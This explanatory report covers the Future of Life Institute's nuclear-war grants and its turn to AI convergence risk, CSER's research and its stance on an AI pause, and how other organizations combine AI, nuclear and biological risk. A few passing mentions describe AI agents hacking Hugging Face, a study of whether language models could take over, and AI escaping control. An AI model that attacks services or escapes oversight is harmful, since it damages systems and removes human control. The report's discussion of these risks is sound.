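Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine near Cuba in October 1962, refused to agree to the launch of a nuclear torpedo. The Future of Life Institute (2017) called this perhaps the most valuable individual contribution to human survival in modern history. FLI honoured him posthumously at a ceremony in London. Two days later, his daughter and grandson appeared on stage in Cambridge with Tegmark and the three founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), according to CSER's *Arkhipov Family awarded Future of Life Award*.

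Petrov was on duty in September 1983 when a computer indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. He made an educated guess that it was a false alarm and reported it as one, and investigators later found that Soviet satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Akhil (2022) wrote in *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* that nuclear war would "almost certainly" have followed if Petrov had passed the warning on. This is too strong, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and they might have noticed that five missiles would be an odd opening attack. But Petrov did spare them a decision they could have got wrong.

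The same newsletter credits the discoverers of nuclear winter with convincing Reagan and Gorbachev to end the arms race, which leaves out Soviet economic decline and years of negotiation. The research began in 1980, when Jeannie Peterson, an editor at the journal *Ambio*, commissioned scientists to investigate the long-term environmental effects of a war fought with half of the American and Soviet arsenals, according to KAUST's *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022). FLI gave the prize on 6 August 2022, the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, while governments were reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a review that ended on 26 August without a consensus. Not all the winners were unsung, since Sagan was one of the most famous scientists in the world and Crutzen had a Nobel Prize.

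The two biological prizes rewarded decades-old work. Foege worked out "ring vaccination", in which health workers find each case of smallpox and vaccinate the people around it instead of the whole population. Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2020* credits this method with making the vaccine supply sufficient to eradicate the disease. Publicizing such people may encourage others, but it added nothing to biosecurity policy.

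FLI first gave the awards for work on AI in December 2024, after seven years of giving them for other work. FLI calls the prize annual, but as of March 2026 it had listed no winner for 2025.

### Ten grants on the consequences of nuclear war

The 2022 award led to FLI's largest nuclear project. That autumn, with threats to use nuclear weapons in the news, FLI invited researchers to apply for at least $3 million in grants, typically $100,000 to $500,000 each for up to three years. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially and ranked them partly by expected scientific impact per dollar. The call, reproduced in FLI's *Nuclear War Research*, asked for work on the consequences of nuclear war, not mitigation. FLI hoped that better evidence would push governments to reduce the danger.

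FLI funded ten projects, including a $500,000 grant to Alan Robock of Rutgers University, who had won its award the year before. His proposal, in Future of Life Institute's *Impacts of Nuclear War on Agriculture and Global Food Security* (2023), starts from an estimate his team had already made. The team ran six scenarios for the amount of soot in the stratosphere through one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, then calculated how many calories each country would have left after people had eaten the stored food. It concluded that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia.

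The team used only one model at each stage, so it could not tell how much the death toll depended on the choice of model. Its estimate of 5 billion deaths also assumes that a given amount of soot reaches the stratosphere, without testing whether a war would put that much there. The ten projects address both problems by working through every step from the choice of targets to food shortages.

#### From targets to smoke

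A warhead aimed at a missile silo on the plains would set fire to grass and crops, whereas one aimed at a port inside a city would ignite buildings, fuel and plastic. Owen Toon of the University of Colorado at Boulder, another of the 2022 winners, proposed to finish a list of military targets in the NATO countries, Russia and Russia's allies. His plan, described in Future of Life Institute's *Studies of Environmental Impacts of Nuclear Conflicts* (2023), also includes a new estimate of deaths from the explosions and a comparison of military with urban targets. Another team set out to write OpenSIOP, open-source software that would let researchers assemble target lists and arsenals, assign warheads to targets, and pass the resulting scenario to other programs. A companion tool, TARGETMAP, would show the public the course of such a war on a map.

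The next step is to model the fires. One team proposed combining a weather model, a model of how fire spreads, and data on the layout of real cities. The combined model would simulate groups of burning cities anywhere in the world and estimate the heat, the smoke and how high the smoke rises. FLI wanted this partly because today's cities look very different from those of 1945. Toon's team planned a database of emission factors, meaning how much smoke and soot each kind of material gives off when it burns.

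In earlier studies, researchers had released all the soot into their models within a day, or even within a single time step, and had left out the other particles in smoke. These include organic and brown carbon, which can outweigh soot more than tenfold in a forest fire. One grantee therefore planned to follow the smoke of a regional war through a series of models, from a single plume up to the whole planet. The extra particles could strengthen or weaken the smoke's effect. FLI noted in its call that an organic coating may make soot absorb more sunlight but shorten the time it stays in the air.

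#### From smoke to famine

To study the cooling, another team chose UKESM1, a model that couples the atmosphere, the oceans and living things at a finer resolution than its predecessors. The team planned to simulate the climate for twenty years after each of three wars: an all-out war between the United States and Russia, a war between India and Pakistan, and a limited war in eastern Europe with as few as ten Hiroshima-sized warheads. For the two larger wars, it would compare the results with those of the older, coarser models. This would test the earlier work, because the new runs could show either less cooling or more.

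Soot also damages the ozone layer, which shields the surface from ultraviolet light. Earlier studies had considered how reactive nitrogen and the heat that smoke absorbs could deplete ozone. Another team proposed to also account for the chlorine, bromine and perhaps iodine released by burning plastics, flame retardants and home insulation. It had found that hydrochloric acid dissolves much more readily in oxidized organic smoke, which helps chlorine destroy ozone faster. The team wanted to know whether a nuclear war could bring back the Antarctic ozone hole, which should close by the 2060s, and make it global. A separate project would estimate how the extra ultraviolet light would affect crops, wild plants and the plankton at the base of the marine food web.

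Two projects concern crops. Scientists built most crop models to study global warming, so the models handle heat and drought better than frost, waterlogged soil and floods. One team planned to correct this in three leading models, and expected existing projections to be too optimistic. The other would run many crop models together for various amounts of soot and estimate how much of the harvest farmers could save by changing planting times or crops. It would also account for shortages of fertilizer and labour.

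Robock's grant covers the last step, from harvests to hunger. His team proposed to use several climate and crop models instead of one each, and to add fuel shortages, radioactive contamination, and the movement of food within and between countries. Some corrections, such as accounting for less fertilizer, raise the estimated death toll, while others, such as accounting for hardier crops and continued trade, lower it. The team also wanted to write software that nuclear states could use to calculate, and avoid, the civilian deaths their own plans would cause.

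### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Everything after the plume depends on one quantity, which is a product of several others:

soot in the stratosphere = number of fires × area of each fire × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of the soot that rises high enough

The terms are multiplied together, so their errors compound. If the true fuel load and the true share that rises are each half of what a researcher assumes, the true amount of soot is a quarter of the estimate.

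The main challenge to Robock and Toon came from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues there simulated the fireball, the fire and the climate after an exchange of 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons between India and Pakistan. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million tonnes in the older studies. But nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain removes it quickly, and the cooling was much smaller. When they placed 5 million tonnes directly in the upper troposphere, they got roughly the same cooling as Robock, so the two groups disagreed about how much soot would reach that height, not about its effect on the climate.

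Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburban landscape with much less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and stopped its simulation before the fire burned out. Reisner's group stood by its result. Fuel load matters so much because more fuel produces more soot and a hotter fire, which lifts the soot higher.

At the request of Congress, a US National Academies committee reviewed the evidence and reported in 2025. It examined the same steps, from the weapons used to the effects on society, and found large uncertainties, including in how much fuel cities contain and how high smoke rises. It did not settle on a death toll. Nuclear winter therefore remains a serious possibility after a large war between the biggest powers, but the outcome of a regional war is less certain.

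FLI had named most of the disputed points in its 2022 call, including fuel loads, the height of the smoke, and its removal by the storm clouds that large fires create. Several of the ten projects address these points directly, and the fire-spread project is the most likely to help because it deals with both fuel and height. FLI's own account of the program describes the plans and marks the money as allocated, but gives no results.

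FLI's choice of grantees is open to some criticism. Robock and Toon helped produce the disputed findings, and FLI had given them both a prize for those findings a few months before it invited proposals. One of the crop teams promised "new and corroborated quantitative evidence for the catastrophic indirect but global effects" of nuclear war before it had run its improved models. Independent reviewers and a variety of models reduce the risk of bias, but a sceptic would trust the program more if FLI had also funded a team that doubted the earlier estimates.

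### The turn to AI convergence

FLI's work on the overlap of AI with other dangers began while the grants were being decided. In 2023 it released *Artificial Escalation*, a short fictional film in which armed forces build AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect an attack and carry leaders' orders, with terrifying results. That November, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023) gave the US government recommendations on the same subject. The following February, *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) gave it recommendations on AI and chemical and biological weapons. FLI's policy staff also covered cyber attacks.

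The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* argues for addressing these subjects together because AI is unusually easy to combine with other technologies, so separate policies for each danger would miss some of the risk. Laboratory regulators do not normally monitor what chatbots can explain, and officials who test chatbots may know little about laboratories.

Even a nuclear project that did not start with AI later turned to it. From January 2022 to December 2024, FLI helped fund the Normandy P5 Initiative, in which experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States discussed how to reduce nuclear risk. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group ran the talks. By February 2025, when the Future of Life Institute (2025) published a policy briefing from them, the subject was responsible AI in the nuclear domain.

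Some people think funding for research on AI and nuclear war is misdirected. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in AI Frontiers, lists FLI among ten funders that have put millions of dollars into scores of studies of the subject. FLI's own awards lend the objection some support, since they honored Arkhipov and Petrov for their actions in crises that arose without AI. But Petrov had time to doubt his computer's warning, and an officer using faster, more persuasive software may not. Both points can be true, in which case a funder concerned about nuclear war should work on the older causes as well as AI.

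### What *Converging Risks* recommends

FLI's largest investment in work on AI's convergence with other risks is an 18-month project with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Jon Wolfsthal, who later signed the Statement on Superintelligence, led FAS's global-risk program when the project began. More than 300 people attended the project's workshops, one of which dealt with AI more capable than today's. In 2024 FAS planned to finish with a global summit in Washington, but the project ended with a gala in May 2026 and a final report, FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026).

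FAS breaks risk down as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat covers who might cause harm and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weak points in systems and institutions, and consequence is the damage. Because the factors are multiplied, reducing any one reduces the overall risk, so governments can combine several imperfect defences. FAS does not put numbers in the formula, and it concedes that the factors overlap when AI itself escapes control, since weak oversight then becomes the source of the threat.

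FAS thinks AI can remove some of the informational barriers to making a dangerous pathogen, but that laboratory skill, unwritten know-how and access to materials remain substantial obstacles. In its worst case, the danger comes less from a new pathogen than from attackers refining their work faster than health authorities can detect and respond to an outbreak. It considers AI unlikely to help terrorists build advanced nuclear weapons in the near term, and worries more about radioactive "dirty bombs", attacks on nuclear facilities, and warning systems that mislead commanders in a crisis.

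The main biological recommendations are:

- Governments and companies should improve DNA screening, disease surveillance and checks on biological supply chains, with the help of AI, before widely available models make harmful work much easier.
- Government testers should examine models against the actual steps of making a weapon, and ask where the bottlenecks are. A high score on virology questions does not show that a model can help someone carry out an attack.
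- Developers should release low-risk defensive tools widely, manage access to riskier ones, and refuse access to the most dangerous by default, with exceptions for trusted defenders.
- Governments should invest in laboratory safety, platforms for vaccines and drugs, and outbreak response.

The last of these would pay off even if AI never helped anyone to make a pathogen, as FAS itself points out.

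On nuclear weapons, FAS wants armed forces to preserve real human control, which requires that officers who must approve a machine's output have the time, information, authority and training to reject it. It advises against putting AI into tightly coupled systems, where each step sets off the next before anyone can intervene, unless there is a strong justification. In those cases, it recommends more testing and backups. It also recommends war games to find out how people behave under pressure, crisis communication, and confidence-building measures with rivals as well as allies. It cites Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the warhead stockpile, as a model for how companies and government can build nuclear safeguards into AI.

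These nuclear proposals cover how armed forces use AI, not the size of arsenals or the alert status of missiles. FLI has its own positions on those two issues, and the nuclear specialists at FAS do other work on them.

The report's AI recommendations also fall well short of FLI's demands. FAS writes that the objective "cannot simply be to slow all AI capability" and should be to speed up protective uses while delaying or restricting those that favour attackers. This does not directly contradict FLI, which wants to stop superintelligence, not every kind of AI. But FAS treats AI beyond human control as one of three views of the future, alongside AI as overhyped and AI as a powerful but normal technology. It recommends measures that make sense under more than one of these views, such as tracking how much AI research AI systems do. FAS also states that the report's conclusions are not necessarily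 the funder's. Aguirre praised the report at its launch as a "clear-eyed map" of how the threats compound.

The project brought nuclear specialists into the debate about AI. One Federation of American Scientists staff member who had started out in nuclear non-proliferation wrote afterwards that they had arrived seeing nuclear weapons as the central existential risk and left thinking much more about how risks are connected. FLI has been trying to persuade people of that connection, and FAS can reach officials who might ignore a group known for wanting a pause. The workshops focused on how AI affects nuclear and biological dangers, and there was no matching effort on the parts of those dangers that AI leaves unchanged.

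### Does any current project leave AI out?

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *Our work* listed 33 current projects as of August 2026. Four clearly touch on nuclear or biological risk. Two of these, the AI convergence project and *Artificial Escalation*, focus on AI by design. The third, a 2024 letter with The Elders, treats pandemics and nuclear weapons as dangers in themselves, but it is finished. The fourth, the Future of Life Award, could again go to someone who worked in the nuclear or biological field, but it most recently went to people who worked on computers. Another project, Building Resilient Futures, sounds as if it might include pandemic defences, but FLI's description mentions neither disease nor nuclear weapons.

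FLI's nuclear publishing has thinned out in the same way. In October 2022 it released an open letter against nuclear escalation and a podcast with Toon within a week of each other. The fifteen later items it files under "nuclear winter", up to February 2026, are all issues of its general newsletter. The February issue's subject line, "85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken", refers to both the Doomsday Clock and the race between AI companies.

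So FLI has no current project devoted to nuclear or biological risk apart from AI, unless one counts its research grants. These do not appear among its 33 projects, but some of the work may still be going on. FLI planned to start paying the grants around September 2023, for up to three years, so the longest would have run out around September 2026 unless renewed, which its rules allowed. Without renewals or a new program, its nuclear work outside AI would consist of its positions on warheads, testing and alert levels.

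## What does the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk do, and does it support an AI pause?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) does research and teaches, and it has no known institutional position for or against an AI pause. Several of its researchers have argued against racing to build advanced AI, and its listed executive director at the time signed the 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). They wrote and signed as individuals. CSER's subjects have shifted as people have joined and left, while FLI's nuclear and biological work has narrowed towards AI.

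### A small centre in a large university

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) belongs to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the university launched in 2023. The institute's two other centres, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, both study AI. CSER launched CFI in 2016 as a ten-year project with £10 million. CSER reports a full-time team of fourteen, less than half the size of FLI's.

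The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) names four research areas: biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI, and the management of extreme technological risk. In January 2025 the menu on its *Events* page had a longer list, which included systemic risk, global justice and the science of global risk. Neither list had a heading for nuclear weapons. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, became director in March 2025. Amadae studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*.

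The table shows four of CSER's senior academics.

| Person | Post | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| S. M. Amadae | Director | Nuclear war and security, climate and collective action, AI and governance |
| Shahar Avin | Assistant research professor | AI risk, including its effect on nuclear risk |
| Charlotte Hammer | Assistant professor | Health security and the epidemiology of infectious disease |
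| Alexandru Marcoci | Assistant professor | AI's effect on social and democratic institutions |

Other researchers work across several risks. SJ Beard, a philosopher with a doctorate on population ethics, develops methods for assessing systemic risks such as those from climate change, according to CSER's *SJ Beard, Academic Programme Manager and Senior Research Associate*.

CSER's influence on policy is hard to measure. Its best-known claim is that workshops it co-organized at the Vatican fed into Pope Francis's encyclical on climate change. The encyclical came out in June 2015, three months before CSER's first postdoctoral researchers started work, so any credit belongs to the founders and their contacts rather than the centre's research. More recently, its researchers have worked inside government agencies on subjects including arms control and online regulation. This gives them a chance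 to change how officials think, but outsiders can rarely trace a decision back to their work.

### The master's degree

CSER's main teaching program is a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience. Its first class of about 30 students from 14 countries graduated in July 2026. Physics Today reported that graduates were going into finance, the civil service and think tanks, among other fields. A doctoral program will take its first students in autumn 2027.

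CSER's *Course Content* lists AI, biosecurity, environmental change, global-scale natural catastrophes and nuclear security as the risks on the syllabus. According to the University of Cambridge, students take 24 hours of core seminars and four specialist courses of six hours each, write two essays, and earn half their marks from a dissertation of up to 12,000 words. A futures exercise also teaches them to build scenarios and reason about several possible outcomes.

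Under the syllabus, students judge proposals for governing dangerous technology by their feasibility, benefits and drawbacks, and both construct and deconstruct popular narratives about existential risk. A student could therefore write a good dissertation for or against an AI pause. One of the course's aims is to place CSER graduates in government and industry as "well-informed partners", and a group campaigning for a prohibition would be unlikely to train staff for the industry it wanted to restrain.

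### Nuclear weapons: a textbook, a survey and an essay

CSER's nuclear course, launched in May 2026, has a free textbook, *Nuclear Weapons, Planetary Risks, and Human Consequences*, which Amadae developed with colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki. It covers alliances, possible cyber-attacks on warhead facilities, and the case for more public participation in nuclear policy. Finland is a good place to teach it because the country long opposed nuclear weapons, but opinion shifted after Russia invaded Ukraine. Alexander Stubb ran for president on openness to nuclear sharing, in which a country helps to host or deliver an ally's weapons.

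Amadae also takes political positions of her own. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines, here’s what you need to know*, she says the United Kingdom is in the "driver's seat" of European proliferation because it has reacquired American B61-12 bombs, and argues that this may violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is disputable. The treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to transfer their weapons, or control over them, to anyone, but NATO governments maintain that bombs stationed in Europe stay in American custody in peacetime. Her remarks still show that a CSER director can criticize government policy in public, so a university rule isn't what keeps the centre quiet about AI.

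In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023), Paul Ingram, then a CSER researcher, tested whether knowing about nuclear winter changes people's support for nuclear retaliation. He surveyed 3,000 people online, half of them British and half American, who read invented news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. He showed half of them graphics about nuclear winter, then asked everyone whether the West should retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fewer than one in five in either country said yes. Support was 16% lower in the United States and 13% lower in Britain among those who had seen the graphics.

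Those are proportional reductions, so the gap was at most about three percentage points. That is a small effect from one reading, and people may not react in a real crisis as they do in a survey. Still, the survey suggests that publicizing nuclear winter could make retaliation slightly less popular, as FLI hoped when it gave its award to the scientists who discovered it.

Avin and Amadae asked how AI might raise the risk of nuclear war without being installed in a launch system in their 2019 essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons, computers and people*. Most earlier writers had worried about AI in nuclear command or in missiles. Avin and Amadae instead classified threats from AI in the surrounding systems, which can still affect what commanders believe and do. For example, AI could be used to forge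 a video of a head of state ordering an attack. The essay is conceptual and does not estimate how likely any of this is, but it widens the question for policymakers, because a promise to keep AI out of launch systems would leave most of these threats in place.

Amadae has since warned of a more direct danger as well, that leaders may have only about 15 minutes to decide and might defer to AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation. People can make the same mistakes without AI. After CSER's role-playing exercises with military leaders, she found it eye-opening how easily they could be persuaded to buy more types of weapons.

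### Pandemics: outbreaks, forecasts and AI under pressure

Hammer leads CSER's work on infectious disease. She joined in January 2025 and founded the IDEA Lab, whose members include a physician-scientist and several research students. She previously worked for public health agencies and humanitarian organizations, and has deployed with the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, through which the World Health Organization sends experts to epidemics. Her expertise is in pandemic preparedness more than biosecurity.

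CSER's earlier work was closer to biosecurity. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Luke Kemp and colleagues looked for developments in biological engineering that would soon matter to society but weren't yet getting enough attention. Thirty-eight participants from several countries proposed issues, scored them in private, discussed them and scored them again. Private scoring makes it harder for one confident participant to sway the group. The final list of 20 included malicious uses of chemicals that act on the brain, and gene drives in farming, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. A scan like this is an inexpensive way to decide what to study next, but it can't prove that an issue is dangerous, and a different panel might have picked a different list.

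In *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories* (2021), Lalitha Sundaram found that discussions about regulating do-it-yourself biology, in which amateurs experiment in community laboratories, tend to overlook how much self-regulation and oversight these laboratories already have. Policymakers often imagine them as places where someone could make a pathogen unobserved. If she is right, governments should first support the existing rules, because a heavy-handed law could drive careful amateurs out of laboratories where others can see their work. Her argument is weaker for people who never join a community laboratory.

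Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a group at CSER and CFI asked how health services could use AI quickly without harming patients. In *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020), Asaf Tzachor, Jess Whittlestone, Sundaram and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that AI could help save lives, but that hospitals and governments under pressure might adopt inadequately tested tools. A diagnostic model trained on patients in one country, for example, may fail on patients in another. The researchers wanted developers to anticipate such problems before deployment and governments to build trustworthy procedures for checking systems. The paper is a commentary with no trial, so it cannot establish whether these safeguards would have been fast enough in spring 2020. FLI's recent work differs in treating AI in biology mainly as a help to attackers.

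CSER still covers these subjects together. Its 2026 conference focused on governance, with sessions on climate breakdown, technology and AI, and emerging threats to health, according to C2D3's *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*.

### Has the centre taken a position on a pause?

People probably associate CSER with the 2023 letter partly because of how FLI listed the signatories. It listed Ó hÉigeartaigh as executive director of CSER and Jaan Tallinn as affiliated with both CSER and FLI. Huw Price, who co-founded the centre with Tallinn, also signed. Affiliations on an open letter identify the signatories and do not commit their employers, though readers could reasonably assume from these names that the centre had endorsed the letter.

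The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* page now lists Ó hÉigeartaigh under CFI, so CSER's best-known signatory no longer belongs to it. Martin Rees, the third founder, has different priorities from FLI. When Physics Today asked for his worst nightmare, he named an engineered pandemic or the breakdown of global electricity and internet networks, and did not mention superintelligence.

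CSER can speak as an institution. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues answered a parliamentary committee's questions "on behalf of" the centre, explaining how it defines extreme risks and why it studies them as connected systems. At other times, its researchers have answered official calls for evidence but noted that the views were their own. English charity law wouldn't rule out a statement on AI, since a university may campaign to change the law if doing so supports its educational purposes. The centre could therefore call for a pause if its members agreed on one.

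It is doubtful that CSER's researchers would agree on an AI pause. The centre aims to gain "the enormous benefits of technological progress" while avoiding catastrophe, which both supporters and opponents of a pause could accept. The closest it comes to practical help for AI restraint may be a bond index one of its researchers developed, which lets large investors see where their money goes and, if they choose, avoid companies working on fossil fuels or AI.

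### What its researchers have argued about racing and restraint

CSER's researchers have written more about whether countries are in an AI race than about a pause. The two questions are linked because the most common objection to a pause is that a rival would carry on. That objection is much weaker if the rival is not racing, or is racing only because it thinks the other side is.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, then at CSER, and Stephen Cave of CFI described three dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Even if no race exists, talk of one can make governments suspicious and discourage them from cooperating. A real race would give developers a reason to skimp on safety, and anyone who won it might hold a dangerous amount of power. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave recommended describing AI as a shared undertaking that could benefit everyone, which is easier to do before governments have tied AI to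 national security.

*Are you really in a race?* (2022), by CSER project manager Haydn Belfield, describes two cases from the nuclear age in which people were wrong about being in a race. Leo Szilárd and other physicists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. Germany had given up any serious attempt by 1942, but the Americans did not learn this until late 1944, and by then the Manhattan Project had its own momentum. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left for reasons of conscience. Daniel Ellsberg, an American nuclear planner, spent the late 1950s trying to close a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. In 1961 he learned that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while some in the US Air Force had expected hundreds or more.

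Belfield argues that people who believe they are in a race should check whether they are, because they may be creating the danger they fear. But he used only two cases and chose them because the feared races were imaginary, so they do not show that most are. The Soviet Union, for example, did race to build its own bomb after 1945. Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar argument about the present in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), when he was at CFI. He found little evidence that China's government was racing the United States towards AI with general human abilities, and warned that American claims to the contrary could provoke such a race. This finding depends on Chinese policy at the time, which can change.

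Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote CSER's parliamentary evidence, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that restraint with powerful technologies has been more common than people think, and that it is easy to miss because a weapon no one built leaves little for historians to study. Several countries considered or started nuclear weapons programs and then dropped them. Sweden, for example, worked towards a bomb in the 1950s and abandoned the idea in the 1960s.

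This is useful evidence against the claim that restraint is impossible. It is less useful for estimating how likely AI restraint is, because a country that dropped a nuclear program saved a great deal of money, whereas a company that stops training AI models gives up revenue. Sweden could also hope that the United States would protect it. A country worried about falling behind in AI has no such protection unless the leading country offers it.

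In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Luke Kemp and Carla Zoe Cremer criticized their own field for too often treating dangerous technologies as inevitable. Scholars of existential risk therefore concentrate on making these technologies safer or developing defences first, they argued, when societies might decide democratically not to build them. Of these writings, theirs comes closest to FLI's position. But Kemp and Cremer cared most about who makes the decision. A moratorium arranged by a few experts and officials would not satisfy them, so their view partly resembles the demand for public consent in the Statement on Superintelligence.

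#### How a halt could be enforced

Belfield and Avin also wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with seventeen co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI and several institutes. They argued that computing power is the easiest ingredient of AI for governments to control. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which officials can detect, count and withhold, and only a few companies can make them. Algorithms and data are much easier to copy and hide.

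Governments could use this to see who is training large models, direct chips towards uses they favour, and enforce rules. One of the more speculative ideas would require several parties to give permission before a risky training run could begin, somewhat like the electronic locks that prevent a single officer from arming a nuclear weapon. A government could use the same machinery to enforce a pause, or only to enforce licences or inspections. The paper describes how to stop a training run but does not claim that anyone should, and it warns that controls on computing could invade privacy and concentrate power.

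Avin has also watched people try to reach such agreements in Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies and decide how to spend their resources as the technology advances. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), he and three colleagues reviewed 43 sessions they had run over four years. Races made the simulated world less stable, and cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players did reach international agreements, but these often proved fragile, and a sudden crisis could change the course of a game.

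The evidence comes from the notes and memories of the people who designed and ran the game, so the finding that races are dangerous may only reflect the rules they wrote. The fragility of the agreements is more informative, because players found it hard to cooperate even when they were strongly encouraged to. That is a warning for supporters of a pause, even though the game supports their concern about racing.

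### Choosing among risks without a campaign budget

CSER's agenda depends on whom it hires, which grants it seeks and what it teaches. It has no campaign budget to divide among AI, nuclear war and pandemics. In early 2020, according to its *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report*, it recruited up to four researchers from any relevant field and let them join existing projects or start work on new risks. Candidates' interests could therefore shape the agenda as much as any ranking of dangers.

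Grants also influence what CSER's researchers study. In April 2024, Marcoci won a grant, announced by CSER, from an Open Philanthropy program on measuring how well AI agents handle real tasks. He chose to apply, but the funder had set the subject. Teaching influences the choice of topics too, because the master's courses change each year with staff research interests and each doctoral student will agree on a topic with the centre. When CSER (2025) advertised for a part-time assistant to the director, the topics were nuclear war and AI's effect on the governance of catastrophic risk, both subjects Amadae studies.

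This arrangement lets the centre study dangers that few donors would pay to publicize, such as moderate volcanic eruptions. Lara Mani, Tzachor and Paul Cole argued in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (2021) that these could cause worldwide damage if they struck near places where shipping routes, undersea cables and air traffic converge. Its researchers can also disagree with each other in print, and military officers may speak more freely to academics than to an organization lobbying against their weapons.

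The drawback is that no one can quickly move the whole centre onto one problem. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, FLI could put new demands to governments within weeks. CSER's director could comment or organize a workshop, but she could not reassign an epidemiologist to AI research or spend a restricted grant on lobbying. CSER also has no list of demands against which outsiders could judge its success, as FLI does.

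CSER also loses expertise when short contracts end or people find other jobs. The assistant's post was initially for 12 months. Whittlestone and Maas, who helped to write the parliamentary evidence, both left for organizations that work more directly on AI policy. FLI helped to fund a five-year directorship that began in July 2023, according to FLI's *University of Cambridge*, but Amadae had succeeded its first holder, Matthew Connelly, by March 2025. CSER still has no known position on a pause, which is some evidence that FLI's funding did not require it to take a particular position.

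## How do other organizations combine the three risks?

Apart from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), organizations that work on nuclear war and pandemics mostly want AI regulated, and those that want AI development halted have no nuclear or biological programs. At an assembly in Rome in July 2026, Nobel laureates and peace groups came closest to combining these causes. They asked governments to make a coordinated slowdown of AI possible and to abolish nuclear weapons, but they made no demands on biological risk.

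| Body | What it wants done about AI | Nuclear and biological work | A recent output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Guidelines for military AI, safeguards on AI in biology | Journalism and expert statements on both | Doomsday Clock set at 85 seconds to midnight, January 2026 |
| The Elders | Regulation by governments and a global norm-setting body | Advocacy on arms control and pandemics | Call to governments on AI, March 2026 |
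| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly | Mechanisms for a coordinated slowdown | Nuclear abolition; nothing biological | Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, July 2026 |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Guardrails; no known call for a pause | Programs on both | International working group on testing AI models for dangerous biology |
| Federation of American Scientists | Delay or restriction of uses that favour attackers; no known call for a pause | Tracking of arsenals, policy work on pandemics and biological attack | *Converging Risks*, 2026 |
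| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | No known call for a pause; its director thought strong measures premature in 2024 | Research, mostly on nuclear war | Study of whether language models could take over, 2024 |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Treaty that halts training if AI is close to escaping control | Names both as dangers; no known program | Treaty proposal, 2024 |
| PauseAI | Pause by international treaty | None | Letter to Google signed by 60 British politicians, 2025 |
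| ControlAI | Prohibition on superintelligence | None | Support from more than 100 British parliamentarians for binding rules, 2025 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | International halt | None | Draft international agreement, 2025 |

### How scientists set the Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is mainly a media organization that covers nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, including AI and biotechnology. Its Science and Security Board sets the Doomsday Clock every year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

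The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, set the Doomsday Clock himself until he died in 1973, and the board that took over sets it by judgment rather than by formula or computer, according to The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*. Board members ask whether humanity is safer or in more danger than a year ago, and than in earlier decades, and then agree on a time. The Clock started at seven minutes to midnight in 1947 and reached 17 minutes in 1991, at the end of the Cold War. In January 2026 the board moved it four seconds closer, to 85 seconds, the nearest it has ever been to midnight, as UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) reported. The change means that the board thinks the world got worse, and it doesn't represent a change in probability.

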